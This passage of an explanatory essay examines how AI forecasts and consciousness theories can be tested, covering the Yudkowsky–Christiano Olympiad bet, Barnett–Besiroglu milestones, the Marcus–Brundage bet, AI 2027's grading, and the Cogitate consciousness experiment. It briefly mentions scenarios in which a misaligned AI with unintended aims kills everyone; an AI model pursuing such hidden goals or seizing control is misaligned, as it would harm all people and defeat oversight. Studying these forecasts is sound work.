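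But the numbers may have had little to do with their theories. Christiano described the bet as mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. One commenter thought the reader should multiply her odds by 1.05 instead of 2, and Christiano agreed that not updating much would be reasonable. As a rough illustration, suppose there's a 20% chance that the two numbers reflect the wider views, and that otherwise both views would imply 12%. The probability of a gold is then 0.2 × 16% + 0.8 × 12% = 12.8% on Yudkowsky's view and 11.2% on Christiano's.

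| How the reader treats the two forecasts | Likelihood ratio | Her confidence in Yudkowsky's view, from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| They follow entirely from the wider views | 2 | 67% |
| They have a 20% chance of reflecting those views | 1.14 | 53% |
| She accepts the commenter's figure | 1.05 | 51% |

The lower figures seem closer to the truth. Yudkowsky also gave the event only a one in six chance, so neither man did well. By Brier's rule, his forecast scored 0.71 and Christiano's 0.85, both far worse than a flat 50%. When Christiano published the terms, another commenter gave the event a 30% chance. Measured by likelihood ratio, which also favoured Yudkowsky over Christiano, that forecast was nearly twice as good as Yudkowsky's.

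The gold medal is also evidence about how AI will develop, regardless of who predicted it. Christiano said in advance that a gold might raise his probability of a hard (very fast) takeoff from 30% to 50%. An update of that size implies he thought a gold was about 2.3 times as likely if a hard takeoff was coming as if it wasn't. A reader who agrees with him, and who gives extinction a 30% chance after a hard takeoff and 10% after a gradual one, would raise her estimate of extinction from 16% to 20%. But if she accepts Yudkowsky's argument that extinction follows superintelligence at either speed, learning about the speed shouldn't change her estimate. The bet Yudkowsky won was therefore evidence about the path, which he had said mattered less than the outcome.

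### When does a failed prediction count?

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) that a theory earns support only from risky predictions, meaning ones that could have turned out false. His example was Einstein's prediction that the sun's gravity would bend starlight by a definite amount, which astronomers tested during an eclipse in 1919. By this standard, the Olympiad result gives almost no support to the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone, because nobody would have given up that claim if the AIs had failed. The claim is still falsifiable in Popper's sense, since building a superintelligence and surviving would refute it. But if the claim is true, nobody would survive the test to learn the result.

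Even a risky prediction rarely follows from a theory alone. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that an experiment tests a theory together with the other assumptions used to derive the prediction, and W. V. Quine extended the point to all our beliefs in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). When the prediction fails, you can keep the theory and blame one of the other assumptions. Both sides in 2021 had assumptions they could blame. Yudkowsky expected regulation to keep even very capable AI from raising economic growth much, and Christiano said that if AI transformed everything by 2025, some important assumptions behind his forecast must have been wrong.

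As Duhem pointed out, a single failed prediction needn't refute a theory, but it can still lower your confidence in it. Suppose you think a theory has a 50% chance of being true. Some event is certain to happen by 2030 if both the theory and an extra assumption are true, and has a 20% chance otherwise. The event doesn't happen. Your confidence in the theory should then fall to 29% if you had given the assumption a 60% chance, but only to 47% if you had given it 10%. A defender who wants to blame the assumption afterwards should therefore have to say beforehand how likely she thinks it is.

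In 1970, Imre Lakatos asked whether the repaired theory predicts anything new. When Uranus strayed from its calculated orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. They calculated where to look, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They tried the same repair when Mercury strayed, but the planet they proposed, Vulcan, was never found. Yudkowsky also made a repair, saying that AI progress between 2015 and 2020 had been even further from Hanson's picture than he had expected, and that he had been wrong in this. Someone who believes in more abrupt progress should give higher odds to surprises, so his 16% is arguably a small predictive success for his view of how abruptly AI improves, but his view of where that improvement ends has had no such success yet.

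### What a theory of endpoints can still be asked for

Yudkowsky's view of the path does rule some things out. He called it "massively overdetermined" that the world economy wouldn't double in four years (growth of about 19% a year) before everyone died. If it did double that fast and people were still alive, he would have been badly wrong about the path. But as he acknowledged, his claim about the endpoint could still be true. He could imagine a way for AI to double the economy first, and thought everyone would still die afterwards.

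It makes more sense to test the premises about superintelligence itself. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training gives AI systems aims their developers didn't intend. Researchers can look for such aims in existing systems, and people who accept the premise can say beforehand what findings would weaken it. If they answer that none would, because existing systems aren't evidence about superintelligent ones, then they can't cite misbehavior in today's systems as support either.

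Past cases can also serve as tests if nobody has looked up the answer. In a follow-up discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano asked whether Yudkowsky had a prediction for the graph of chess programs' strength over time, and whether neural networks would show up on it as a noticeable jump. Someone who answers before seeing the graph risks as much as she would on a question about next year. But it matters who picks the cases. Yudkowsky's favourite examples were the first aeroplane, the first nuclear reactor and the gap between chimpanzees and humans, and he conceded that interesting cases may get the most attention in histories. A fairer test would draw technologies at random from a list that neither side had written.

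Finally, the theory needs a deadline, so that it counts against the theory if the predicted outcome hasn't happened by then. Christiano asked whether it would be surprising if AI were a pretty big deal in ten years but there was still no "crazy AGI". Yudkowsky said it would be mildly surprising. Suppose this means he gave it a 40% chance and a slower forecaster gave it 80%. If AI is a big deal in September 2031 but there is still no crazy AGI, the odds on his view of AI's pace should halve. This wouldn't affect the claim in his book's title, which only applies once somebody builds a superintelligence. The deadline for that claim would have to be counted from an event that people can observe, such as the first year in which AI systems do all AI research without human help. If he allowed ten years from then, and people were still alive and in charge after that, he would have to count it against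 the theory.

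## What short-term predictions have the sides in AI debates made, and how did they turn out?

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, two of Mechanize's founders, offered to bet against a forecast of dangerous AI three years before they complained that stories of AI doom can't be falsified. The forecast, posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2022, gave a better than 30% chance that AI would reach "extremely dangerous levels of capability" within three to seven years. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu called this strongly overstated and listed seven milestones that should be very easy for an AI only a few steps short of AGI. They offered to bet at even odds that no more than one of the seven would happen before 2026, or to risk $500 to win $1,500 on a version for 2030.

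| Milestone | Barnett's view of it in March 2023 |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Guessing already scores 25%, and the trend pointed to 90% within a few years |
| A training run with 10³⁰ operations or $1 billion of hardware | The existing trend would get there in about three and a half years |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems are routine |
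| Over 80% on the hardest APPS programming problems at the first attempt | Wrong programs could pass the tests |
| A gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad | Probably easier than Christiano had suggested |
| A robot that reliably washes and puts away dishes at near human speed | Still a good prediction |
| A self-driving Tesla that makes under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | 100,000 miles isn't very far |

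Two people accepted the bet, one for each date. Other readers objected that the bet didn't contradict the post it was responding to. A taker could expect to profit from the 2030 version only if they thought there was at least a 75% chance that two or more milestones would be met. The post's estimate was only about a 30% chance of something much more dramatic, so someone could easily agree with it and still turn the bet down.

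Barnett thought he would probably lose the 2030 bet, but he took it because he stood to gain on average as long as his chance of winning was above 25%. Since he expected to lose, he must have given at least an even chance that two or more milestones would be met. A loss could therefore favour his opponents' view by at most two to one, even if they were certain of the outcome. A win would have been much stronger evidence. If his opponents put the chance of two or more milestones at 95% and he put it at 55%, a win would have favoured his view by nine to one.

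Barnett lost quickly. A few months after the offer, Google's researchers greatly improved the record on MATH. Barnett then downloaded the problems, apparently for the first time, and found that many were simple exercises. The previous record of 6.9% had come from a version of GPT-2, an old and fairly small model. He lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030, then conceded in March 2023 and paid. Besiroglu conceded that December, two years before the earlier deadline. AI systems have since reached all the benchmark and mathematics milestones. The robot and Tesla milestones were still unmet when the last of these was reached.

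Barnett also changed his long-run view, though only partly because of the bet. In *Updating my AI timelines* (Barnett, 2022), he moved his median for the first year in which the world economy grows by more than 30%, or something comparably large happens, from about 2070 to 2047. His reasons included ChatGPT's ability to reason over many steps, a forecasting model he had built, and updates by almost everyone else. When a reader argued that he should now accept the claim he had bet against, he refused, because he saw a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and changing the economy. He had written the same thing in April 2022, before there was any result to explain.

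### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known sceptic of generative AI, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks they agreed on in December 2024. They also agreed that an AI able to do eight of them would be strong evidence of general intelligence. The long-run question is whether AGI is close.

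They expected an ordinary adult to manage four of the tasks: following a new film, following a new novel, writing an accurate short biography or obituary, and learning almost any new video game within hours. Two require a professional's skill: writing legal briefs without invented cases and producing over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a customer who can't program. The other four would be difficult for even the most capable people. An AI would have to write Pulitzer-quality books, write Oscar-quality screenplays, make Nobel-quality discoveries, and translate published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

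Marcus and Brundage will have a panel of judges decide what was feasible at modest cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. A task can count even if no company has tried it, whereas Metaculus's question about weakly general AI can resolve as no simply because nobody ran the test. But the result will depend heavily on the panel's judgment.

Brundage will give $20,000 to charity if he loses, and Marcus will give $2,000 if he loses. The odds are therefore fair to Brundage only if he has at least a 10/11, or 91%, chance of winning. If he were certain of seven tasks and doubted only the Pulitzer, the Oscar and the Nobel, he would need at least one of those three to win. If the three are independent, he would have to give each a 55% chance to reach 91% overall. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus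 and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance of winning.

By accepting the bet, Marcus showed only that he put Brundage's chance of winning below 91%, and the two men warn readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds. If Marcus wins, that would be strong evidence that Brundage was overconfident, but it wouldn't show that Marcus had forecast well.

The judges will rule after the end of 2027, so none of the ten tasks has an official result. The tasks about films, novels and obituaries are easy to test because they need only a recent example and a careful marker. In early 2025, Metaculus forecasters already gave a 99% chance that AI would read novels reliably before 2030. The video game, the legal brief and the long program are harder to test, because the judges would need many trials to be confident that an AI had met the standards of "almost any", "cogent" and "bug-free". More trials would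 not settle whether a work deserves a Pulitzer or an Oscar.

Translating proofs has the strictest test. Marcus and Brundage softened it after mathematicians raised concerns, and it now requires 20 successes on 20 papers from different fields. A system that can handle 95% of papers would pass only about 36% of the time. The 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026, many with computer-checkable proofs, suggest that AI is getting close, but a system's own proofs may be easier for it to translate than proofs written by people. Brundage could also cite the best of those results as Nobel-quality discoveries, and the judges would have to decide whether any of them is "paradigm-shifting".

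Sceptics have won some of these disputes. In 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet against him in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, and an investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Even people who expect AGI soon don't claim that Musk was right, but his error hardly counts against them, since few of them had shared his forecast.

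### A scenario written in 2021

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote his predictions as a story, *What 2026 looks like* (2021). He described each year from 2022 to 2026 in turn, trying to make each a plausible continuation of the one before. The long-run claim behind it was that AI was on course for AGI within a few years. In 2022 he thought that if 2026 looked roughly as he had described, AGI would be very near.

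Daniel Kokotajlo wrote his story about the years up to 2026 more than a year before ChatGPT came out. In the story, companies train text predictors to become chatbots, have them write "notes to self" before they answer, and later organise several of them into "bureaucracies" that check each other's work. The notes are now known as chain-of-thought reasoning and the bureaucracies as multi-agent systems. Collier (2026) went through the story with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, and also credited him with foreseeing that AI companies would earn back their training costs in 2023 and that America and China would fight over chips.

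He was wrong about several other things. He expected new chip factories to end the shortage by 2024, but builders finished them late and the shortage got worse. He expected AI propaganda to split Americans into groups with separate internets. He also expected AI assistants to play video games with their users. He told Collier that he could have avoided this last mistake by roughly calculating the cost of processing images.

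*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 predictions from the story's first three years. Nineteen were right, nine were partly right or ambiguous, and seven were wrong. The share that were entirely right fell from seven of nine for 2022 to five of ten for 2023 and seven of sixteen for 2024, as you would expect when each year's predictions build on the previous year's. The grader spent about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. He thought Kokotajlo had predicted technical developments better than their effects on society.

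It is harder to judge how much credit Kokotajlo deserves, partly because the predictions were loosely worded. The grader counted the claim that 2024's models wouldn't be substantially bigger among the most impressive successes, but Collier listed it as a miss because some companies did train bigger ones. Many of the successes also depend on the same insight, that language models would keep improving as companies scaled them up, so nineteen successes amount to far fewer than nineteen independent tests.

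The story also contained no probabilities, and nobody published a rival version to compare it with, so it can't give us a likelihood ratio. Readers should update a lot if they remember how fanciful it sounded in 2021, but only a little if they thought then that most well-informed researchers would have told much the same story. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that Kokotajlo "got it all right" and then lists exceptions, including the propaganda. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, isn't a neutral judge, since he worked with Kokotajlo on the next scenario.

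Collier, who describes herself as an instinctive moderate, found the record unsettling and asked how much it should increase her general trust in Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo replied, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either". He pointed out that his new scenario covers less time but many more technological changes, which should make it harder to get right.

### Two forecasts from April 2025

Kokotajlo, Alexander and three others published that new scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds AI agents that help with its own research. In early 2027 the agents take over the company's programming work, which speeds up the development of better agents, and by the end of the year the company has superintelligence. In one of the story's two endings, the AI kills everyone.

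Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* in the same month. They think AI will transform the economy as electricity and the internet did, but over decades. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, building useful products and getting people to adopt them, and argue that each can only happen so fast. Factory owners, for instance, got little benefit from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them, which took decades. Hospitals and airlines also have to be careful with systems that make unpredictable mistakes.

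Over the next few years, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to keep improving but people to adopt it slowly where errors have serious consequences. They also expect more and more jobs to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results. They distrust benchmarks as a guide to these changes because a test such as the bar exam covers only a small part of what lawyers do.

The two groups met, and later in 2025 they published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", roughly an AI that matches human experts in all areas, but would not be normal if strong AGI arrived and spread soon. They also agreed that strong AGI might not come this decade, and that AI would probably saturate most existing benchmarks soon but might still fail regularly at mundane tasks. They expected AI to be at least as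 important as the internet.

These agreements rule out many obvious tests. If both groups expect AI to keep beating benchmarks, another beaten benchmark has a likelihood ratio close to one, so it barely favors either view. An AI's failure to book a flight is equally weak evidence. The groups disagree about what happens once AI can do most of the work of AI research. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect progress to accelerate sharply within a year or two. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the need for experiments and real-world experience to hold it back.

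Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions about capability. They wrote that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions are risky and relevant, since a superintelligence would presumably be good at these tasks. But they gave neither a probability nor a date, and the wording is ambiguous. If an AI proved much better than professional fundraisers at getting people to donate money, a critic could call the persuasion prediction refuted, and a defender could reply that donating isn't against the donor's interests.

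They also gave no numerical forecast for the main quantities in *AI 2027*. If they had predicted that those quantities would move at 30% of the scenario's pace, and the true figure was 65%, both forecasts would have been equally far off. Without their number, a reader can take 65% to mean that Kokotajlo was nearly right or that his critics were right.

### Grading the scenario's first year

The 65% pace comes from AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). The project, which Kokotajlo founded, compared 15 quantitative predictions with what had happened by the end of 2025. It gave each a multiplier, where 1 means that events moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out, and the scenario had the leading company at $500 billion by June 2025. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, so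 a rise that took about two months in the scenario actually took about six, a pace of roughly a third.

The 65% figure depends a good deal on how the project averaged its predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on pace, so the project averaged within each category first and then across categories. This gave between 58% and 66%. A simple average of all 15 would have been 75%, and the median 84%. Suppose seven computing predictions score 100% and four other categories have two predictions each at 50%. The average over predictions is then 73%, while the average over categories is 60%. The project had a sensible reason for averaging by category, which is that it is mainly uncertain about what a given amount of computing can achieve. In July 2026 it revised its estimate to about 75%.

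Dividing the story's timings by the pace gives new dates. In the story, the year of takeoff runs from about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, it would run from 32 to 51 months after, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The project then allowed for slower growth in computing and staff, which moved the dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030. At 75%, without that allowance, takeoff would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028.

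This procedure assumes that the scenario has the right sequence of events and is wrong only about their speed, so almost any result can be explained by moving the dates later. Evidence against the sequence would have to be something the scenario rules out at every speed, such as AI doing nearly all AI research without progress accelerating, and nothing that happened in 2025 could have shown that.

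Several of the individual grades are also open to dispute. The scenario predicted that agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72%. AI Futures Project gave the best actual score as 74.5%, for Claude Opus 4.1. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside assessment, gives the same model 80% that August and calls the scenario's forecast remarkably close. The scores probably differ because Anthropic also published a higher one for a setting in which the model chooses among several attempts. AI made 19% of the predicted gain by the lower score and 62% by the higher one. OpenAI's later audit of the benchmark makes both figures doubtful. If about a sixth of the problems had tests that rejected correct answers, a model that solved every problem correctly could have scored as low as 84%, below the scenario's 85%.

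How well the project forecast METR's time horizons depends on which of its curves you use. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the project's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve it originally published, which contained an error. The 0.66 figure is the right one for holding forecasters to what they published, but someone who mainly wants to know when AI will automate programming might prefer the corrected curve.

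The project considered most of its qualitative predictions on pace, including the one about bioweapons. Its evidence for that one was that OpenAI and Anthropic had both raised their official risk levels. But Anthropic did so as a precaution, saying that it couldn't rule out the need for stronger safeguards, which is a weaker claim than saying its model could help build a weapon. The scenario also had OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The project now thinks the leading company is at most two months ahead, and a reader complained that it doesn't name the leader. Another reader, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, objected that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong. The scenario's disaster follows from its claims about alignment, so the 65% doesn't cover the part of the story that people fear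 most.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues moved their long-run forecasts later during 2025. By February 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of coding was 2029, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had become slightly shorter again.

### What the end of 2026 can show

In its February grading, the project listed what it would watch next. In the scenario, the leading company has $55 billion in annualised revenue and a $2.5 trillion valuation in 2026. Reuters, citing one unnamed source, reported in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. In September, Axios reported from unnamed sources that OpenAI's was near $70 billion, and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

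| Measure | Scenario for 2026 | Early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $55 billion | Probably passed |
| Leading company's valuation | $2.5 trillion | OpenAI seeking about $1.4 trillion |
| Task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time | About three working weeks | Too long for METR's tasks to measure |
| Speed-up of AI software research due to AI | 1.9 times | No agreed figure |

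The speed-up matters most because the acceleration in the story depends on it, but it is very hard to measure. In a METR randomised trial, experienced open-source developers took longer over their tasks when they could use AI tools from early 2025. In a later survey, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that AI doubled their coding speed. The survey covered a different setting and newer tools, and people can misjudge how much a tool helps them. Even doubling coding speed wouldn't double the speed of research. If a researcher spends half her time coding and half on experiments, she would finish in 75% of the time, a speed-up of 1.33.

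After METR's trial, the project had to lower its estimate of how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025, so its estimate for the end of the year was about the same as its original estimate for the start. Whether AI's help grew during 2025 is therefore a separate question from whether the forecast was right. The project expects that it will still be hard at the end of 2026 to be highly confident about whether takeoff will begin in 2027.

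### Does the argument move from benchmarks to the economy?

In all these disputes, questions about what AI can do in a test generally resolved first. Barnett and Besiroglu's benchmark milestones were met before the ones involving the robot and the car. Kokotajlo's technical predictions were more accurate than his social ones. This pattern could suggest, perhaps wrongly, that whenever AI passes a test, sceptics shift to claims about its economic effects, which can't be refuted for years.

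In December 2022, an anonymous sceptic commenting on *Updating my AI timelines* roughly agreed with the predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, but expected "many headlines, much handwringing" and little economic effect. He thought AI would be restricted to short, self-contained tasks, and that nobody would let it act unsupervised where mistakes would be serious. People might use it to find the best price for a laptop, he thought, but they wouldn't give it their bank details and tell it to buy a better one whenever a good model came out.

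Kokotajlo rightly asked what would count as a domain "where correctness matters", and predicted that moving goalposts would be a problem. The sceptic was wrong about short tasks, since METR has measured time horizons of at least 16 hours. His claim about unsupervised use might still be defensible, depending on how much supervision a person has to give. Neither man offered a probability. Kokotajlo was too optimistic in expecting that an assistant would be able to order a USB stick online by 2024. By his own project's account, such assistants were still struggling to find users in 2025.

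But some economic measures are available quickly. Companies report revenue every quarter, for example. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey that asked people to forecast both AI revenue and benchmark scores. According to the AI Futures Project's summary, respondents expected AI to reach 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and it reached 81%, but they underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two.

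Two people have also bet on AI revenue, and each has given a probability. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, a writer called Remmelt gives himself about a 25% chance of winning, and his opponent gives him about 4%. One sign of a crash, under their terms, would be Nvidia earning less than $8.5 billion from data centres in any quarter before the end of 2026. In the quarter to July 2026 it earned $89 billion, according to Fortune. If no crash comes, the likelihood ratio will be 96/75, or 1.28 in the opponent's favour. Both men expect slower progress than in *AI 2027*, so the bet can't provide much evidence about that scenario, but it shows that people can write an economic question that resolves within two years.

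Predictions about AI's effect on output in the rest of the economy take longer to test. A bank can pay for an AI model this quarter and take years to reorganise its work around it. Meanwhile, the payment adds to the AI company's revenue without making the bank more productive. Narayanan and Kapoor predict this delay. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario also had no AI-driven GDP growth by 2026, so ordinary GDP growth so far is consistent with both views. Kokotajlo says that, if anything, he underestimated how widely people would use AI, since he predicted hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users by 2026 and puts the actual number in the billions.

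A critic can therefore fairly turn to economic effects if she said in advance that she would, as Barnett did, and if she says what growth or adoption she expects and by when. The test also needs a starting point that both sides can recognise. The AI Futures Project uses the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. An outsider can't observe that preference directly, but a company could report how much work its programmers still do. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence about a year after the Automated Coder arrives, and Lifland about two years after. If AI research is still moving at roughly its old speed three years after it arrives, both will have been wrong about the part of their forecast that Narayanan and Kapoor reject. Narayanan and Kapoor could make this a two-sided test by giving their own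 probability of that outcome.

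## How have rival theories of mind been tested within years?

Theories of consciousness are even harder to test than forecasts about AI, because researchers can observe a person's brain and behaviour but not her experience. In June 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of fine wine that within 25 years someone would find a specific signature of consciousness in the brain. Koch and Francis Crick had been looking for such a signature, the smallest pattern of brain activity that is sufficient for a particular experience, such as seeing red. They left aside why brain activity should feel like anything at all, which Chalmers calls the hard problem. Koch conceded the bet in June 2023.

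### A bet without milestones

By 2017 neither man could remember the exact terms of the bet. Per Snaprud, a journalist who had interviewed Chalmers the day after they made it, found the interview on an old cassette (New Scientist, 2018). On the tape Chalmers describes the signature as "a small set of neurons characterised by a small list of intrinsic properties", and says he thinks they said fewer than ten. An intrinsic property could be a neuron's pattern of firing.

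Koch and Chalmers then disagreed about how to apply the recovered terms. Koch now supported a theory that ties consciousness to the way neurons are connected, so he wanted to count the connections at the back of the cortex as intrinsic properties. Chalmers replied that the theory's measure of consciousness described a network rather than particular neurons. Scientific American's *A 25-Year-Old Bet about Consciousness Has Finally Been Settled* describes the target more loosely, as a "clear" neural pattern. Under that wording, Koch would have won if researchers had found a clear pattern spread over a large network, but he probably would have lost under the wording on the tape.

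Only Koch could win before the deadline, and he could still win after any number of proposed neural correlates of consciousness had been ruled out. For a while he and Crick favoured the claustrum, a thin sheet of neurons beneath the cortex. In 2014 a case study described a woman who stared blankly whenever doctors stimulated hers. But another patient stayed fully conscious after encephalitis destroyed his claustrum. Koch hadn't named the claustrum in the bet, so he could drop it and wait for another candidate.

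The years without a discovery could have counted as evidence if Koch and Chalmers had said how likely they thought one was by a given date. Suppose Koch had given a 70% chance of success within 25 years and Chalmers 10%, and each thought the chance was the same every year. Ten years without a discovery would then have favoured Chalmers by 1.6 to 1, twenty years by 2.4 to 1, and the full 25 by 3 to 1. Without those numbers, Koch could keep expecting the discovery to come late, and in 2018 he told Snaprud that a lot could happen in five years.

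The result is also weak evidence about the hard problem, because someone who thought neuroscientists would take fifty years to find Koch's signature should have bet on Chalmers's side too. According to Upworthy, Koch then offered Chalmers double or nothing on finding a brain marker of consciousness by 2048, and Chalmers accepted.

### Two theories and what their supporters predicted

Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) reports that more than twenty theories of consciousness still had serious supporters. When Itay Yaron, a doctoral student at Tel Aviv University, surveyed more than 400 experiments, he could largely predict which theory each one would support from its design alone. If a design will favour the same theory whatever the truth is, its result has a likelihood ratio close to one, which means it provides little evidence for or against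 that theory.

The Templeton World Charity Foundation is funding a series of adversarial collaborations to test rival theories of mind. The first, Cogitate, began with a workshop in Seattle in March 2018. Like the 2023 project on AI risk, it brought opponents together to look for predictions on which they disagreed, but these opponents could also run an experiment. Stanislas Dehaene represented global neuronal workspace theory and Giulio Tononi represented integrated information theory.

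Dehaene (2026) summarises the workspace idea, which goes back to the psychologist Bernard Baars. In this account, the brain has many specialised processors working at the same time, such as those for faces and spatial orientation. At any moment, only one group of them gets its output into a workspace of limited capacity, which broadcasts it to all the others. Being conscious of a face means that this broadcast makes information about it available for decisions, memory and speech. Dehaene expects the broadcast to begin with a sudden burst of activity, or "ignition", across a network in which the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, plays an especially large part.

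Tononi instead starts by listing properties that he thinks every experience has, such as being unified and specific, and asks what a physical system must be like to have them. He concludes that consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself as a whole, in a way its separate parts could not. He calls the amount of this integration phi. The cerebellum contains about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, but its modules work largely independently, so its phi is low. This would explain why damage to it often leaves consciousness intact. Tononi expects phi to be highest in a "hot zone" towards the back of the cortex, where neurons form a dense grid. His theory also implies that a simple grid of logic gates could be highly conscious, which many critics find absurd.

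Broadcasting and phi are hard to test directly, so the two sides predicted where and when the brain would be active. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*.

| Question | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read off what a person sees? | The prefrontal cortex, among other areas | The back of the cortex, with nothing to gain from adding the prefrontal cortex |
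| How long does the activity last? | A burst when the image appears and another when it disappears | As long as the person sees the image |
| Which areas synchronise? | Areas specialised for faces or objects with the prefrontal cortex, briefly | The same specialised areas with early visual areas, throughout |

The two sides also agreed in advance what would count as a pass or failure and how much each prediction mattered. For instance, they considered the prediction about where in the brain the image could be read off less important for Tononi's theory than for Dehaene's.

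In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) tested 256 people. Participants saw faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like symbols, one at a time, for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In each block they looked for two targets, such as a particular face and a particular object. Letters and symbols were then irrelevant to the task, though participants still saw them clearly. By comparing relevant and irrelevant images, the researchers could separate the brain activity that goes with seeing something from the activity that goes with acting on it.

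The study used three recording methods because each has limits. Functional MRI, used with 120 people, tracks blood flow and shows where activity happens but is too slow to time it. Magnetoencephalography, used with 102 people, measures the brain's magnetic fields and times activity well but locates it less precisely. The other 34 participants were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls, which record both location and timing well but only where doctors happened to place them. Researchers with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data. For the first two methods, they tuned their analysis on a third of the usable data and reported results from the rest.

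### What the brains did

The researchers trained a program to guess from brain activity whether a patient was looking at a face or an object. It was right more than 95% of the time using electrodes at the back of the brain and about 70% of the time using prefrontal ones, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Both theories passed this part. But the program could tell which way a face was pointing only from activity at the back of the brain. It couldn't do so using prefrontal electrodes, and with magnetic recordings it was right 35% of the time, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. Even that small difference could have come from signal leaking from elsewhere. This is a problem for Dehaene's theory, because people looking at a face are surely conscious of which way it points.

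Tononi's theory passed the test on duration because 25 of the 657 electrodes at the back of the brain stayed active for as long as the image was on the screen, though most face-selective electrodes responded only briefly. Information about a face's orientation also faded after half a second, even when the face stayed in view. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the pair of bursts that Dehaene had predicted. Many responded when the image appeared, but not when it went away. The same analysis found the pair of bursts in ten electrodes elsewhere, so it could detect the pattern.

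Neither side's prediction about synchrony held up on the measure they had agreed on. The specialised areas synchronised with early visual areas, but only briefly and at lower frequencies than Tononi's side had predicted. A different, exploratory measure showed the prefrontal connections Dehaene expected, at about the right time. This supports him only modestly, because the researchers turned to that measure after the agreed one had supported neither prediction.

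The project leaders presented the results in New York in June 2023, at the event where Koch conceded his bet. A chart marked successes in green and failures in red. Integrated information theory got slightly more green, and the audience reacted as if it had won, but the leaders insisted that no theory had. Scientific American's *Where does consciousness come from?* calls the result "effectively a draw".

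### How did each side explain its failures?

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who advised the project, had warned its leaders that adversaries don't change their minds. When they see an inconvenient result, he said, "their IQ leaps 15 points" as they look for ways to accommodate it.

Melanie Boly, a supporter of Tononi's theory, suggested that the missing synchrony might be due to limited sampling. This was reasonable, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Ferrante and colleagues accept that limited sampling might be the reason, but they say no earlier study had tested the prediction under better conditions. Tononi's side also suggested that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies than they had predicted. This revision to an auxiliary assumption can earn them credit if they name the frequencies before the next experiment.

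Dehaene suggested that the second burst was missing because people's minds had wandered, so they weren't conscious of the image disappearing. But the researchers found no trace of the burst even for images that were relevant to the task, which people had more reason to watch closely. This doesn't quite refute him, since the task was to recognise an image, not to notice when it vanished. Researchers could ask people to press a button when the image disappears, but then a prefrontal burst might come from preparing to press it. The experiment included irrelevant images to avoid this ambiguity.

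The missing second burst seems to be the more damaging of the two failures. Electrodes in the same region had responded strongly when the images appeared, so low sensitivity is unlikely to explain the absence. Anil Seth, a consciousness researcher who wasn't involved in the study, told Scientific American that he considered the absence a significant challenge.

### Did the experiment test the theories or just their maps of the brain?

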